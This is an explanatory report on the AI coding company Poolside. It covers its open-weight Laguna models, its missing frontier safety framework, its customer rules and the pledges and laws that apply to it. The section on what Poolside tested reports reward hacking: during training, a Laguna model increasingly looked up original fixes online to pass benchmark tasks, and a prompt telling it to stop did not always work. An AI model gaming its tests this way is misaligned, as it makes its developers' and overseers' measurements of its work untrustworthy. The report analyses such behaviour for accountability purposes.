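# Poolside's public position on AI safety and its lack of a published frontier safety framework

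## Poolside's AGI goal and what a frontier safety framework is

Poolside is an American company that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models to write software. Jason Warner, a former chief technology officer of the code-hosting site GitHub, and Eiso Kant, a software developer, founded it in April 2023. Their stated goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at human level or above. Several larger companies with the same goal have published a frontier safety framework, a document that sets out which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for, what level of capability prompts it to act, and what it will then do. Poolside was not known to have published one as of 5 December 2026.

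### The company

Investors valued Poolside highly from early on. Berthelot and Ghosh (2024), in *AI startup Poolside nears $3 billion valuation before ever releasing product*, described a Paris-based startup little more than a year old. According to Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, Poolside closed a $500 million round the next month, led by Bain Capital Ventures with Nvidia among the investors, and had raised about $626 million in total by then. According to labindex, an online directory of AI labs, Poolside's customers are mostly very large companies and public-sector agencies, which run its models inside their own systems. Some of the government work is for defence.

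In June 2025, Konrad (2025) reported in *'Alien Intelligence'* that both founders still believed they could beat bigger companies to AGI. Fourteen months later, they explained to their investors why the race had become too expensive, in a letter that the newsletter Latent Space quotes at length. At the end of 2025, they had six weeks to raise $2 billion for a cluster of 40,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, but they missed the deadline and lost the cluster. They wrote that they still believed 10,000 to 20,000 such chips would produce a model to rival the current frontier, but that the following year's frontier models would need a cluster more than ten times larger.

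The letter announced a deal with Nvidia. *Nvidia pays $6bn for Poolside's model factory* (Dina, 2026) reports that Nvidia is paying $6 billion for a non-exclusive licence to the in-house software Poolside uses to build models, offering jobs to 109 of Poolside's staff, and investing $1 billion in what remains of the company. Poolside intends to pass the $6 billion on to its investors. The founders are staying, but sources differ on which of them is chief executive. Poolside's vision page lists Warner, while Dina names Kant. Shortly before the deal, Kant said that fewer than 115 engineers and researchers worked on the models, so if most of the 109 accept, few of the people who trained the models will be left. The founders told investors they were not ready to share their new plans, so everything Poolside has published about its purpose dates from before the deal.

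### Reaching AGI through software

Warner and Kant give the fullest statement of that purpose on the company's vision page, *Poolside's journey to AGI*, where they argue that mastering software development is the fastest path to AGI. Their reasoning is that building a large program over many steps takes a model of the world, the ability to plan, and the judgement to compare designs. They think these abilities make up much of human intelligence, so a system that acquired them through code could apply them elsewhere. Coding tools can also be sold immediately, and they want the company to survive long enough to reach AGI. They therefore plan three steps: first assist developers, then let anyone build software with the AI leading and the human helping, and finally extend the AI's abilities to all other fields.

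A research essay with the same title, *poolside's journey to AGI*, explains the training method. Wang, Zinov and colleagues write that the web is finite and that most of it records finished answers without the thinking that led to them. Reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, can supply new material if something checks each attempt, and in software a machine can do this. Poolside copies a real software project into a sandbox and sets the model a task there. Compilers and test suites then show whether the attempt worked, and training reinforces whatever led to success. The essay describes millions of such environments and a later stage in which agents, models that act by themselves over many steps, learn from work on live production servers. Wang and colleagues want to continue until the model's reasoning "surpasses our own".

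The argument's weak point is the step from software to everything else, which Warner and Kant offer as their opinion. Their 2026 letter makes this step look weaker, because in it they separate problems that more intelligence can solve, such as writing software or proving theorems, from problems like curing cancer, where little progress is possible without experiments in the physical world. On that account, skill gained from code carries over to the first group but is not enough for the second. They also predict that open-source models will turn human-level ability into a cheap commodity.

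The founders, Warner and Kant, write that "today we're still far from" the sufficiently advanced AI they think a future of abundance requires.

Poolside's vision page, research essay and investor letter do not discuss risk. As of June 2026, the vision page had nothing on misuse, accidents or loss of control. The research essay uses the word "safe" once, to describe the sandboxes as a "safe playground" for agents. The investor letter mentions recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the building of better AI, but as a reason computing costs will rise. Other developers' frameworks commonly treat it as a danger to test for. A vision page is partly a recruiting document (this one ends with a link to open jobs), so its omission of risk is weak evidence about the company. Still, Poolside made its public case for building AGI without publicly explaining what could go wrong.

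### The Laguna models

Poolside's 2026 models are called Laguna. They all use a mixture-of-experts design, in which only some of the model's parameters, the active ones, process each token (a word or piece of a word). The number of active parameters largely determines how much the model costs to run, while the total number determines how much memory it needs.

| Model | Released | Total parameters | Active parameters | Licence |
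|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laguna XS.2 | April 2026 | 33 billion | 3 billion | Apache 2.0 |
| Laguna M.1 | April 2026; weights in June | 225 billion | 23 billion | Apache 2.0 |
| Laguna XS 2.1 | 2 July 2026 | 33 billion | 3 billion | OpenMDW-1.1 |
| Laguna S 2.1 | 21 July 2026 | 118 billion | 8 billion | OpenMDW-1.1 |

Poolside said at launch that Laguna XS.2 was its first release with open weights, meaning that it published the model's parameters. Anyone can download, run and modify such a model, and nobody can recall the copies. The larger M.1 was at first available only through Poolside's servers. According to labindex, Poolside made open releases its default in June and published M.1 too, including the base version, which has not had the later training that shapes a model's behaviour. Both licences in the table are permissive, allowing commercial use and modification. Poolside gives a political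 reason for the policy: "We believe the West needs strong open-weight models."

The company's own figures show how close these models come to the frontier. Poolside's *Introducing Laguna S 2.1* (2026) ranks 22 models on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of long tasks that an agent carries out on the command line. Laguna S 2.1 came eleventh, solving 70.2% of the tasks, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol came first with 88.8%. For every model, Poolside used the highest score available from the vendor, the benchmark's makers or a third party. The gap was much wider on DeepSWE, a harder test with longer tasks, at 40.4% against 73.0%.

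Poolside concedes that Laguna S 2.1 is "not yet at the frontier", as The Next Web's *Poolside releases Laguna S 2.1, the open-weight coding model* reported. In the headline of its press release, Poolside (2026) claims only that it is the West's most capable open-weight model. The restriction to the West matters because Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model more than twenty times the size, scored 88.3% on the same benchmark. Laguna S 2.1 fits on a single desktop machine, and Poolside says that only frontier models had its abilities in long-running agent work six months earlier.

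The series' speed of improvement matters as much as its rank. Laguna XS 2.1, released in early July, scored 33.4% on Terminal-Bench and 0.3% on DeepSWE. Nineteen days later, Poolside released S 2.1, which scored 70.2% and 40.4%. An assessment of the series based on XS 2.1 would have been badly wrong by the end of the month. Both models had the same pre-training data. The difference came mostly from reinforcement learning and other training after pre-training, and partly from scale and fixes to the training code.

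These figures are from July, and the companies at the top of the table have since released newer models. Poolside said at the time that it had started training a larger Laguna model the week before. As of early December 2026, neither that model nor any other successor to S 2.1 had appeared.

### The parts of a frontier safety framework

Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023, under the name Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within about eight months, and a wider group of companies promised to write their own at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The documents differ in detail, but in each one the developer says it will take certain steps before going further if a model turns out to have a certain capability.

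The first part is a list of risks. Most frameworks include cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, and many add AI that can carry out AI research or escape human control. For each risk, the developer sets a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability that calls for stronger safeguards or a halt. A vague threshold such as "significant cyber risk" hardly constrains the developer, who can decide that a bad result is not significant. A test can show whether a model has crossed a more specific threshold, such as "breaks into a defended network without human help."

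The tests, called dangerous-capability evaluations, measure whether a model could give serious help with severe harm. Ordinary benchmarks are a poor substitute. Laguna S 2.1's 70.2% score, for example, measures useful work at a command line. The same skills would help an intruder, but the score does not measure how much. A good evaluation also tries to find the most a model can do by giving it proper tools and plenty of time and disabling its refusals, because a less thorough test can underestimate the danger. The framework should also set when testing happens, since a developer that ships a new model every few weeks can release many models between annual reviews.

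The developer must then choose safeguards for each threshold in advance. For a model on the company's own servers, these can include request filters, customer identity checks, and monitoring for suspicious use. The developer must also protect the weights from theft, because those controls don't apply to a stolen copy run elsewhere. Publishing the weights has the same effect, since the developer can't filter requests to copies that other people run, and users can also train away the model's refusals. A company that publishes weights by default therefore has to evaluate each model before deciding to publish it, because that decision is the last safeguard the company fully controls.

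The last part of a framework covers accountability, without which the rest is only a statement of good intentions. It sets out who makes the decision, who outside the launch team sees the evidence, what the company publishes, and how it may change the rules.

### An invented case

Suppose a developer has finished training a coding model and plans to publish its weights in two weeks. Its framework sets the cyberattack threshold at five successes in ten attempts to break into a realistic, defended company network without human help. The previous model succeeded once.

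Testers take a version of the new model that does not refuse requests, give it an intruder's usual tools and let it run for as long as it makes progress. It breaks in on six of ten attempts. The developer sets aside the launch date, restricts which employees can reach the weights and moves them to more secure machines. It cancels the open release because none of the safeguards in its framework would work once someone downloaded the weights. It may still offer the model through its own servers after engineers have built filters and monitoring and outside specialists have spent an agreed period trying to get past them. If the specialists succeed, the developer delays the release. A named executive signs the final decision, an independent reviewer reads the evidence, and the company publishes a summary that includes the break-in rate.

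A developer without a framework might do all of this anyway, but outsiders couldn't know beforehand and would have no published commitment to cite if it went ahead with the launch. Even with a framework, the obligation is limited because the company wrote the rule and, unless the law requires it, can rewrite it, perhaps just when following it becomes expensive. Staff under pressure can also argue that the test network was too easy. Careful frameworks guard against these problems by setting the threshold somewhat below the level of real danger and by requiring the company to publish its reasons for any change.

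Other documents that also make a company look responsible would not have stopped the launch. An acceptable use policy would forbid customers to break into networks. But it binds users, and the usual penalty is closing their account, which does not stop someone running a downloaded copy. A security certification such as ISO 27001 shows that an auditor has checked how the company protects its systems and data. That is somewhat relevant to theft of the weights, but the auditor does not examine what the model can do.

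A model card, which describes one finished model, comes closer and could well report the six break-ins. Many cards cover only practical matters. NVIDIA's *Laguna XS 2.1* (2026) lists the licence, the release date and intended uses such as agentic coding and terminal tasks. Even a card with full danger tests describes a model that the developer has already decided to release, and it does not commit the developer to anything about the next one.

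## What Poolside's documents say about safety, and what they leave out

Most of Poolside's published safety rules apply to its users. The company tells customers what they may not build and makes them responsible for checking what its models produce. It has published far less about its own duties, but it has released very detailed records of how its latest model behaves on coding tests. These records are the best evidence available to an outsider, although Poolside released them to support its benchmark scores.

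### Rules for customers

The main document is Poolside's *Acceptable Use Policy*, dated 27 November 2024. Customers may not use the company's products for terrorism, cybercrime, trading in illegal or "highly regulated" weapons, or compromising critical infrastructure. They also may not use the models to build certain kinds of software, including facial recognition, predictive policing, and programs that automatically decide who gets a loan or a job. Poolside also prohibits anything that would count as high-risk under the EU AI Act, which attaches extra duties to such uses.

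Read literally, these bans are broad. According to Sacra's *Enterprise Control vs Consumer Speed*, Poolside sells to organisations with more than 5,000 developers, including banks. A bank could use the models to tidy up its internal tools, but not to write the program that approves its loans. One item forbids any "sensitive, critical, unsafe, high-risk, or hazardous" use, which could cover much of what large companies do with software. This gives Poolside grounds to act against almost any customer that worries it, but doesn't help customers work out what is allowed. The bans don't name biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, so the general wording about weapons would have to cover them.

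The policy's requirement for human review is weaker than its heading, "Human-in-the-loop", suggests. Customers must carry out any human review the law already requires. Poolside gives the example of legal, medical or financial advice to consumers, which a qualified professional must check first. Poolside doesn't require human approval when an agent changes code or runs commands on its own, which is mainly what the Laguna models do.

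Poolside may slow, suspend or end a customer's access for breaking the rules, but it first has to find out about the violation. When customers run the models inside their own systems, Poolside would probably depend on what they chose to report.

The policy is also two years old and predates Poolside's first open-weight release by 17 months. The company promised to update it as the technology and its risks changed. Poolside's *Terms of Use* (2026) give a web address for the current version, but a copy of that page saved on 17 November 2026 shows the Terms of Use instead. The copy may be faulty, but if the website is at fault, customers have agreed to follow a policy they can't read at the address in their contract. No newer policy had turned up by 5 December 2026.

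### Exceptions for governments

Poolside lists warfare as a hazardous use, and its ban on surveillance software includes "battlefield management applications", yet it sells to defence organisations. These positions are compatible up to a point, since a defence ministry has plenty of payroll and logistics code for a model to work on. But Poolside also reserves the right to sign contracts with some government customers that "tailor use restrictions to that customer's public mission and legal authorities", provided that it judges the remaining restrictions and safeguards adequate.

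An army's public mission includes fighting wars, so the clause could remove the ban that matters most for that customer. Poolside doesn't name any use that is off limits under every contract, and it doesn't promise to publish exceptions or let anyone outside the company review them. The contracts are private, so outsiders can't tell whether Poolside has lifted the ban on warfare for anyone.

Other customers have a less obvious route to an exception. If the policy conflicts with a customer's agreement, the policy takes precedence unless the two sides have agreed otherwise. A private defence contractor could therefore negotiate different rules, and in that case Poolside hasn't even committed to judging whether the safeguards are adequate.

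Poolside's standard terms for the US government cite the Defense Department's purchasing rules, drop the customer's duty to cover Poolside's legal losses, and replace California law with federal law. They keep the acceptable use policy in force, so permission for military use would have to come from a separate contract. Poolside also promises not to make material changes without the government's consent. If that promise covers the acceptable use policy, which is part of the agreement, Poolside could not tighten the policy for an existing government customer without that consent.

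### Monitoring and security

Poolside states in its Terms of Use that it "does not test, monitor, or verify output". The sentence is part of a warning to customers to check answers before relying on them, and is meant to limit the company's liability when an answer is wrong. Poolside does test its models, at least for coding ability, so the sentence is less damning than it looks out of context.

The sentence is still hard to reconcile with the section on training data. Customers can opt out of having Poolside train on their content, but the company may still use content flagged for "safety review", which it says helps it detect harmful material and enforce its policies. Its definition of content includes output, so Poolside seems to do some monitoring. The sentence most likely means that Poolside may look at output but doesn't promise to. The company doesn't explain what triggers a flag,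 whether a person does the review, or what happens to a user who asks for help breaking into a network.

Poolside holds customers responsible for what an agent does under the permissions they set, unless Poolside's gross negligence or wilful misconduct caused the harm. This may be a normal way to divide liability, but it means customers need to know how often the agent oversteps its instructions, and Poolside hasn't published a figure.

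Closing accounts also doesn't stop people who use Poolside's free web chat, which offers web search and basic code execution without a login. Poolside could block a user's connection, but a determined user could come back on another.

Poolside describes its security only in general terms. It promises "commercially reasonable safeguards" for customers' content, and Poolside's *Privacy Policy* (2026) refers to "appropriate" physical, technical and organisational measures for personal data. Neither document names a certification, and searches found no Poolside page listing any. Banks usually ask suppliers for this kind of evidence, so Poolside may well provide it privately. Both promises cover data from or about customers, but not the theft of model weights that the company has not released.

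The model card for Poolside's newest model, *Laguna S 2.1*, gives an email address for reporting security vulnerabilities and safety concerns. The Terms of Use forbid probing Poolside's products without written permission, except under its vulnerability disclosure policy. We could not find that policy, so outside researchers don't know what testing the company allows or how quickly it will respond to reports.

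### What binds someone who downloads a model

The Terms of Use don't cover the open models. Poolside states in the definitions that its models have their own open-source licences and "are not Products for purposes of this Agreement". People who use Laguna S 2.1 through Poolside's own software accept the Terms and, with them, the acceptable use policy, but people who only download the weights from Hugging Face, the site where Poolside publishes them, don't accept either.

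The two permissive licences add little on safety. Apache 2.0 has no list of forbidden uses, and its conditions mostly concern patents and the notices that people must keep when they share copies. Poolside sums up the newer licence, OpenMDW-1.1, on the Laguna S 2.1 model card as permission to use and modify the model "freely for commercial and non-commercial purposes".

Under the heading "Intended and Responsible Use" in the same card, Poolside says users are responsible for confirming that the model suits their purpose. It adds that they "should" follow its acceptable use policy, which reads as a request. If the licence already allows free use, a sentence on the card probably can't withdraw that permission, though a court might disagree.

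The request is also hard to follow because Poolside's terms conflict. The 2024 policy forbids users to reverse-engineer the company's models or build competing products, but the 2026 licence lets anyone reverse-engineer the model and sell a modified version. The likeliest explanation is that nobody revised the policy when Poolside began publishing weights.

Poolside also advises against bypassing the model's "safety guardrails" without putting "substantially equivalent mitigations" in place. This is sensible advice, and FriendliAI, a company that hosts AI models, repeats it on its page for Laguna S 2.1. But Poolside hasn't explained what the guardrails are, so a developer who wanted to replace them would have to find out by experiment what the model refuses to do.

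People who download the model still have to obey the law, and breaking into a network is a crime whatever the licence allows. People who use the model through another company's servers must also accept that company's terms. NVIDIA, for instance, applies its own terms of service to its trial of Laguna XS 2.1. People who run a copy on their own hardware face the fewest constraints.

Poolside has held back one version, the base model of Laguna S 2.1, and asks people who want it for research or further training to send an email. A base model is less likely to refuse requests, so screening those emails could be a safeguard. But Poolside doesn't say how it decides who gets access. It had already published the base model of the larger M.1, so it may be holding this one back for reasons other than safety.

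### What Poolside has tested

Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) doesn't make up for the company's thin policies with thorough safety tests. The 37-page report on how Poolside built its April models covers training data, hardware failures and coding benchmarks in great detail. But it includes no test of whether the models could help someone cause severe harm, no account of testers trying to misuse them, and no description of training them to refuse.

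The reward in reinforcement learning depends on whether the model's work passes its tests, with small penalties for malformed commands, tool errors and giving up too early. It doesn't depend on whether the task was harmful. Poolside also graded web pages before training on them, and used the grade "clearly harmful" for pages that would harm the training through severe logic errors, toxic patterns or misinformation. Any guardrails the models have must come from a part of the process that Poolside hasn't described, or from the examples of other models' work that it trained them on.

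Some of the training bears on control. Poolside taught its models to obey limits set by whoever deploys them, such as a ban on certain tools. It found that without this training, more than half of the agentic tasks earned no reward because the model had broken such a limit before anyone assessed its code. The company built an automated judge to score obedience to each instruction and checked it against human judgements. The scores would interest anyone deploying an agent, but Poolside used them to guide its own work and did not report them for the finished models.

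Poolside was more open with Laguna S 2.1. For every benchmark score in the release announcement, it published the full trajectories, which are step-by-step records of what the model did, for each trial in the final evaluation set. The model attempted each task three or four times. This substantial disclosure lets outsiders check the scores, look for cheating, or study what the model does when it gets stuck.

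The announcement also reports reward hacking, in which a model gets credit for a task without doing it as intended. Near the start of the later training stages, an AI judge flagged fewer than 2% of attempts as reward hacking. As training continued, the rate rose above 50% on the SWE-bench family of tests, in which models fix problems in real software projects. Staff found that the model was looking up the original fixes online and applying them. After Poolside added a line to the prompt telling the model not to use solutions from the web, the rate generally fell back below 2%, except on two other benchmarks.

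Poolside argues that looking up a fix is good behaviour in ordinary work and a problem only because it makes the test less valid. That is reasonable, since a human programmer would do the same. But the model had also found a route to success that its developers didn't intend, it took that route more often as training continued, and telling it to stop didn't always work. Poolside's checks were meant to protect the benchmark scores, while a framework that covered loss of control would call for further tests in which the shortcut did some damage, such as switching off a security check.

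The announcement's "Limitations" section lists three product faults: trouble with other companies' agent software, badly formed tool commands and a tendency to think for too long. The section does not mention misuse.

Other results are relevant to the risks that frameworks usually cover, but Poolside presents them as engineering results. Terminal-Bench 2.0, one of the benchmarks in the Poolside technical report, has a task called "crack-7z-hash", whose name suggests that it involves recovering the password to an encrypted archive. Poolside reports only the total score, though a separate score for tasks like this would be a small start on measuring cyberattack skills.

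A Poolside researcher had Laguna S 2.1 work on the software the company uses to train and evaluate its models. Over 20 attempts, with a benchmark after each change, the model made the software 5.2% faster and cut its memory allocation by about 70%. The gain in speed is modest, but Poolside's agents already design and run some of its experiments, and the company writes in its technical report that it expects them to pursue research directions autonomously over time. Poolside hasn't said at what point, if any, its models' ability to do AI research would call for stronger safeguards.

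Poolside already has much of the infrastructure it would need to test its models for dangerous capabilities. It runs evaluations automatically on every training experiment, including on unfinished models, and can execute code written by the models in thousands of sandboxes at once. Adding tests for dangerous capabilities would still take specialist work, especially in areas outside software.

The founders' vision page and investor letter do not discuss risk. The technical report lists both founders among its contributors, who are grouped under either research and engineering or partnerships and delivery. It lists no safety group, though in a company this small, people may do safety work under another title.

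### The search for a framework

As of 5 December 2026, a search of Poolside's legal pages, the Laguna S 2.1 model card, the technical report, the release announcement and the founders' statements of purpose had found no frontier safety framework. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, also tracks published frameworks. Its December 2025 survey, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, counted twelve companies with one, not including Poolside. The survey predates every Laguna model, so it can't rule out a framework published since.

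The largest remaining doubt concerns Poolside's Trust Center, because the search did not cover its contents. Poolside's acceptable use policy directs readers there for the company's "Trust and Safety practices and recommendations". Poolside may also have internal tests and release rules that it has never published. The table compares the usual parts of a framework with the closest material found elsewhere.

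| Part of a framework | Closest published material |
|---|---|
| List of severe risks | None found for Poolside's own models; the 2024 policy lists uses forbidden to customers |
| Capability thresholds | None found |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | None found; Poolside publishes coding benchmarks, full trajectories for Laguna S 2.1 and checks for reward hacking |
| When testing happens | Automatic evaluations during training, with no danger tests described |
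| Safeguards on hosted models | Power to suspend users; safety review of flagged content, without details |
| Protection of unreleased weights | None found; general promises cover customer and personal data |
| Conditions for publishing weights | None found; the base version of Laguna S 2.1 is available on request |
| Accountability | An email address for safety concerns; no named decision-maker or outside review of releases found |

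## Which safety pledges and laws apply to Poolside

Poolside does not seem to have broken a promise or a law by not publishing a framework. It is not on any signatory list found for the main industry pledges, and its models appear to have used too little computing power to fall under the laws that require a framework. The European Union's basic rules for AI models very probably apply to it, but they mostly concern documentation and copyright.

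### The Seoul Commitments

Of the pledges, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies made at the Seoul summit on 21 May 2024, come closest to requiring a framework. The companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk from a model, explain how they would stay below them, and publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. According to the UK government, which organised the pledge with South Korea, they also agreed "in the extreme" to hold back any model whose risks they could not sufficiently reduce.

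The original sixteen were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI. MLex (2025) reported that four more had joined by 7 February 2025: Nvidia, the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI, and Magic, a small American company that, like Poolside, trains coding models. The official page, the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), was last updated the same day. A December 2025 copy of METR's online tracker, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, covers all twenty companies, and Poolside is not one of them.

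All twelve companies that METR counted as having a published framework had signed the pledge. The pledge may have pushed some of them to write one, although Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had theirs before the summit. But six signatories, including Mistral AI, still had no framework ten months after the deadline.

Even if Poolside had signed the pledge, it might have argued that its models weren't covered. The pledge defines frontier AI as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, and Poolside concedes that Laguna S 2.1 is not yet at the frontier. Nvidia, which has invested in Poolside, did sign, but its promises cover only its own models. Those could include any it builds with the software it has licensed from Poolside.

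### Three pledges in late 2026

Three more pledges followed between September and December 2026, after Poolside had agreed its deal with Nvidia.

On 29 September, President Trump signed a voluntary accord at the White House with six technology executives. They came from Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Their companies agreed to put internal controls in place, have an independent auditor check that the controls work, and have a board committee evaluate the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it can't be enforced in court. *Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos and Mark Zuckerberg among 31 guests* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a much larger group at lunch that day, so not everyone who attended the lunch signed the accord.

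The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, agreed at a meeting that President Macron hosted on 9 November, is more relevant to Poolside because it deals with open weights. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine company signatories: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists ten, adding Sakana AI. Poolside is on neither list.

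Developers who signed promised to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to support independent testing where the risk justifies it. They also acknowledged the danger of "abliteration", which alters an open model so that it stops refusing requests, but didn't commit to any particular remedy. They promised to be able to shut a model down, but only for operations "within their control", which excludes downloaded copies. A company that publishes weights by default could therefore sign without changing its release policy. Hugging Face, where Poolside publishes its models, did sign, but the text has no rules for sites that host other developers' weights.

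In the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories promise to work towards a common framework for evaluating frontier models. The Call does not require each company to publish its own thresholds either. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration was weak. Scott (2026), in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, notes that it was unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments and that Google and Meta had not signed. Poolside could still join, since Scott also notes that the declaration was still open to new endorsements.

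The Dumfries House Principles are the newest of the three and the hardest to check. The Ditchley Foundation, which runs discussions on international affairs, published the ten statements on 4 December. They came out of a meeting between King Charles and AI leaders in September. According to the summary in *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* (Constantin, 2026), they state that caution at the frontier is common sense and that AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design.

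It isn't clear that anyone formally signed the principles. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* cites the BBC in calling Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft signatories. But the Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) mentions only people who contributed. It names six companies and adds "other major technology companies", so Poolside could in theory be among them. The foundation says the principles are not meant to prescribe a system of regulation, and a contributor would not have promised to publish a framework.

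No evidence was found on whether Poolside was invited to join any of these pledges or declined to. By September its founders had told investors that the race to the frontier had become too expensive, which may have made it a less obvious company to invite. Its absence from the pledges is therefore weak evidence of its attitude to safety.

### The EU Code of Practice

Companies choose whether to sign the EU's code for general-purpose AI. Those that do can use it to show that they comply with the EU AI Act, which binds them whether or not they sign. A copy of the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) from 9 September 2026 lists 21 full signatories, plus xAI, which signed only the safety chapter. Poolside is not listed, but the Commission warns that new signatures can take time to appear, and Poolside could have signed since.

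The code has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters apply to every provider of a general-purpose model. The Safety and Security chapter calls for a document much like a frontier safety framework, but it applies only to the most advanced models, which the Act classes as having systemic risk. Unless Poolside has such a model, signing would commit it to respecting copyright and documenting its models, but not to testing them for dangers.

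The list includes small developers such as Pleias and LINAGORA, so Poolside's size would not have kept it off. Meta and Nvidia, which are far larger, are not on it. A company that is not on the list must still obey the Act and show that it does so in some other way.

### What the AI Act asks of a model like Laguna

The Act applies to any company that places a model on the EU market, including by offering its weights for download, wherever the company is based. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission suggests treating a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic steps, called floating-point operations (FLOP), and it can generate language or turn text into images or video.

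This figure is an indicator, so a model that exceeds it but can do only one narrow task doesn't count. Poolside would struggle to use that exception for a coding model, because it offers its models in a public web chat and its founders' whole case for reaching AGI is that skill in software carries over to other fields.

The Act gives providers of general-purpose models four main duties: keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. It exempts providers of open-source models from the first two if the licence allows free use, modification and sharing, and the developer publishes the weights and information on the model's design and use. The open Laguna models probably qualify, though Laguna M.1 probably did not between April and June 2026, when customers could use it only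 through Poolside's servers.

The open-source exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk once its training compute passes 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider must then notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model for systemic risks and reduce them, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and tampering. A provider can contest this classification. The Commission can also apply it to a model below the threshold, based on factors such as the model's abilities and how many businesses use it.

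These duties have applied to new models since August 2025. The Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### Estimating Laguna's training compute

As a rule of thumb, a model's training compute is about 6 × active parameters × training tokens. For each token, training takes roughly two operations per active parameter to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out how the parameter should change. The table uses this rule to show how many training tokens each of the three sizes of Laguna model would need to reach the main legal thresholds. The last column is for the threshold used in California and New York.

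| Model size | 10²³ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion active (Laguna XS) | 5.6 trillion tokens | 556 trillion | 5,556 trillion |
| 8 billion active (Laguna S) | 2.1 trillion tokens | 208 trillion | 2,083 trillion |
| 23 billion active (Laguna M) | 0.7 trillion tokens | 72 trillion | 725 trillion |

Baseten, a company that hosts AI models, says M.1 was pre-trained on 30 trillion tokens. By the rule, pre-training took 6 × 23 billion × 30 trillion, or about 4.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This is 41 times the EU's indicator for a general-purpose model, but about two-fifths of its threshold for systemic risk.

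The hardware makes the estimate plausible. Carahsoft, a distributor, gives the same token count on its product page *Laguna M.1* and says that Poolside used 6,144 Nvidia H200 chips. Each can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at peak. If they averaged 40% of that, a reasonable assumption for a large training run, training would have taken about 20 days.

The estimate leaves out everything after pre-training, but the Act's preamble says the total should include steps such as fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. Reinforcement learning can take a lot of compute because the model has to generate many attempts, including those that fail. Poolside's *Laguna M.1-base* describes the checkpoint from before this stage, so the 30 trillion tokens don't indicate how much compute reinforcement learning used.

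M.1's later training would have had to use about 1.4 times as much compute as its pre-training for the model to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. That would have taken roughly four more weeks on the whole cluster at the same efficiency, and probably longer in practice, since generating text tends to use the chips less efficiently. Later training on that scale seems unlikely for M.1, but it is possible because Poolside relies heavily on reinforcement learning.

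No token count was found for Laguna S 2.1. If it was trained on 30 trillion tokens, pre-training would have used about 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well under M.1's total, even though it scores better than M.1. Compute is a crude proxy for ability, and a developer that uses it more efficiently can build stronger models without getting closer to the threshold.

The larger model that Poolside was training in July could cross the systemic-risk line. A model trained on 30 trillion tokens would cross it in pre-training alone if it had about 56 billion active parameters. Kimi K3, the Chinese model that beat Laguna S 2.1 on Terminal-Bench, has 50 billion, according to Poolside. A Laguna model of that size would end pre-training at 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and a modest amount of reinforcement learning would take it over the line. If Poolside then offered the model in the EU, the company would have to assess and reduce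 the model's systemic risks, even if the weights were open.

### California and New York

Two American states go further than the EU's basic rules by requiring some developers to publish a framework. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, counting any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. They must all publish a report when they release such a model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Only those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year must also publish a framework and follow it. Developers above that revenue threshold can be fined up to $1 million per violation of these rules.

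New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The bill the legislature first passed would have covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power for training. Hochul negotiated amendments that brought it close to California's law, with the same compute and revenue tests. Companies that meet both tests must publish a framework and report safety incidents within 72 hours. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal those laws, but Congress or the courts could still override New York's or California's.

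Poolside is far below the compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. M.1's pre-training used about 4% of that, and the same cluster would need about 15 months to do the rest. The 40,000 GB300 chips that Poolside failed to pay for at the end of 2025 could have reached the threshold in about a month, assuming a peak of about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second each and, again, 40% of peak speed. If the founders had raised the $2 billion in time, Poolside might well have come under California's law in 2026.

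Poolside may soon lose its exemption under the revenue test, because Nvidia's $6 billion licence fee is twelve times the limit. If the fee counts as gross revenue and Poolside receives it in 2026, that exemption would end in 2027, even though the company plans to give the money to its investors. Poolside would then avoid the framework requirement in both states only by staying under the compute threshold.

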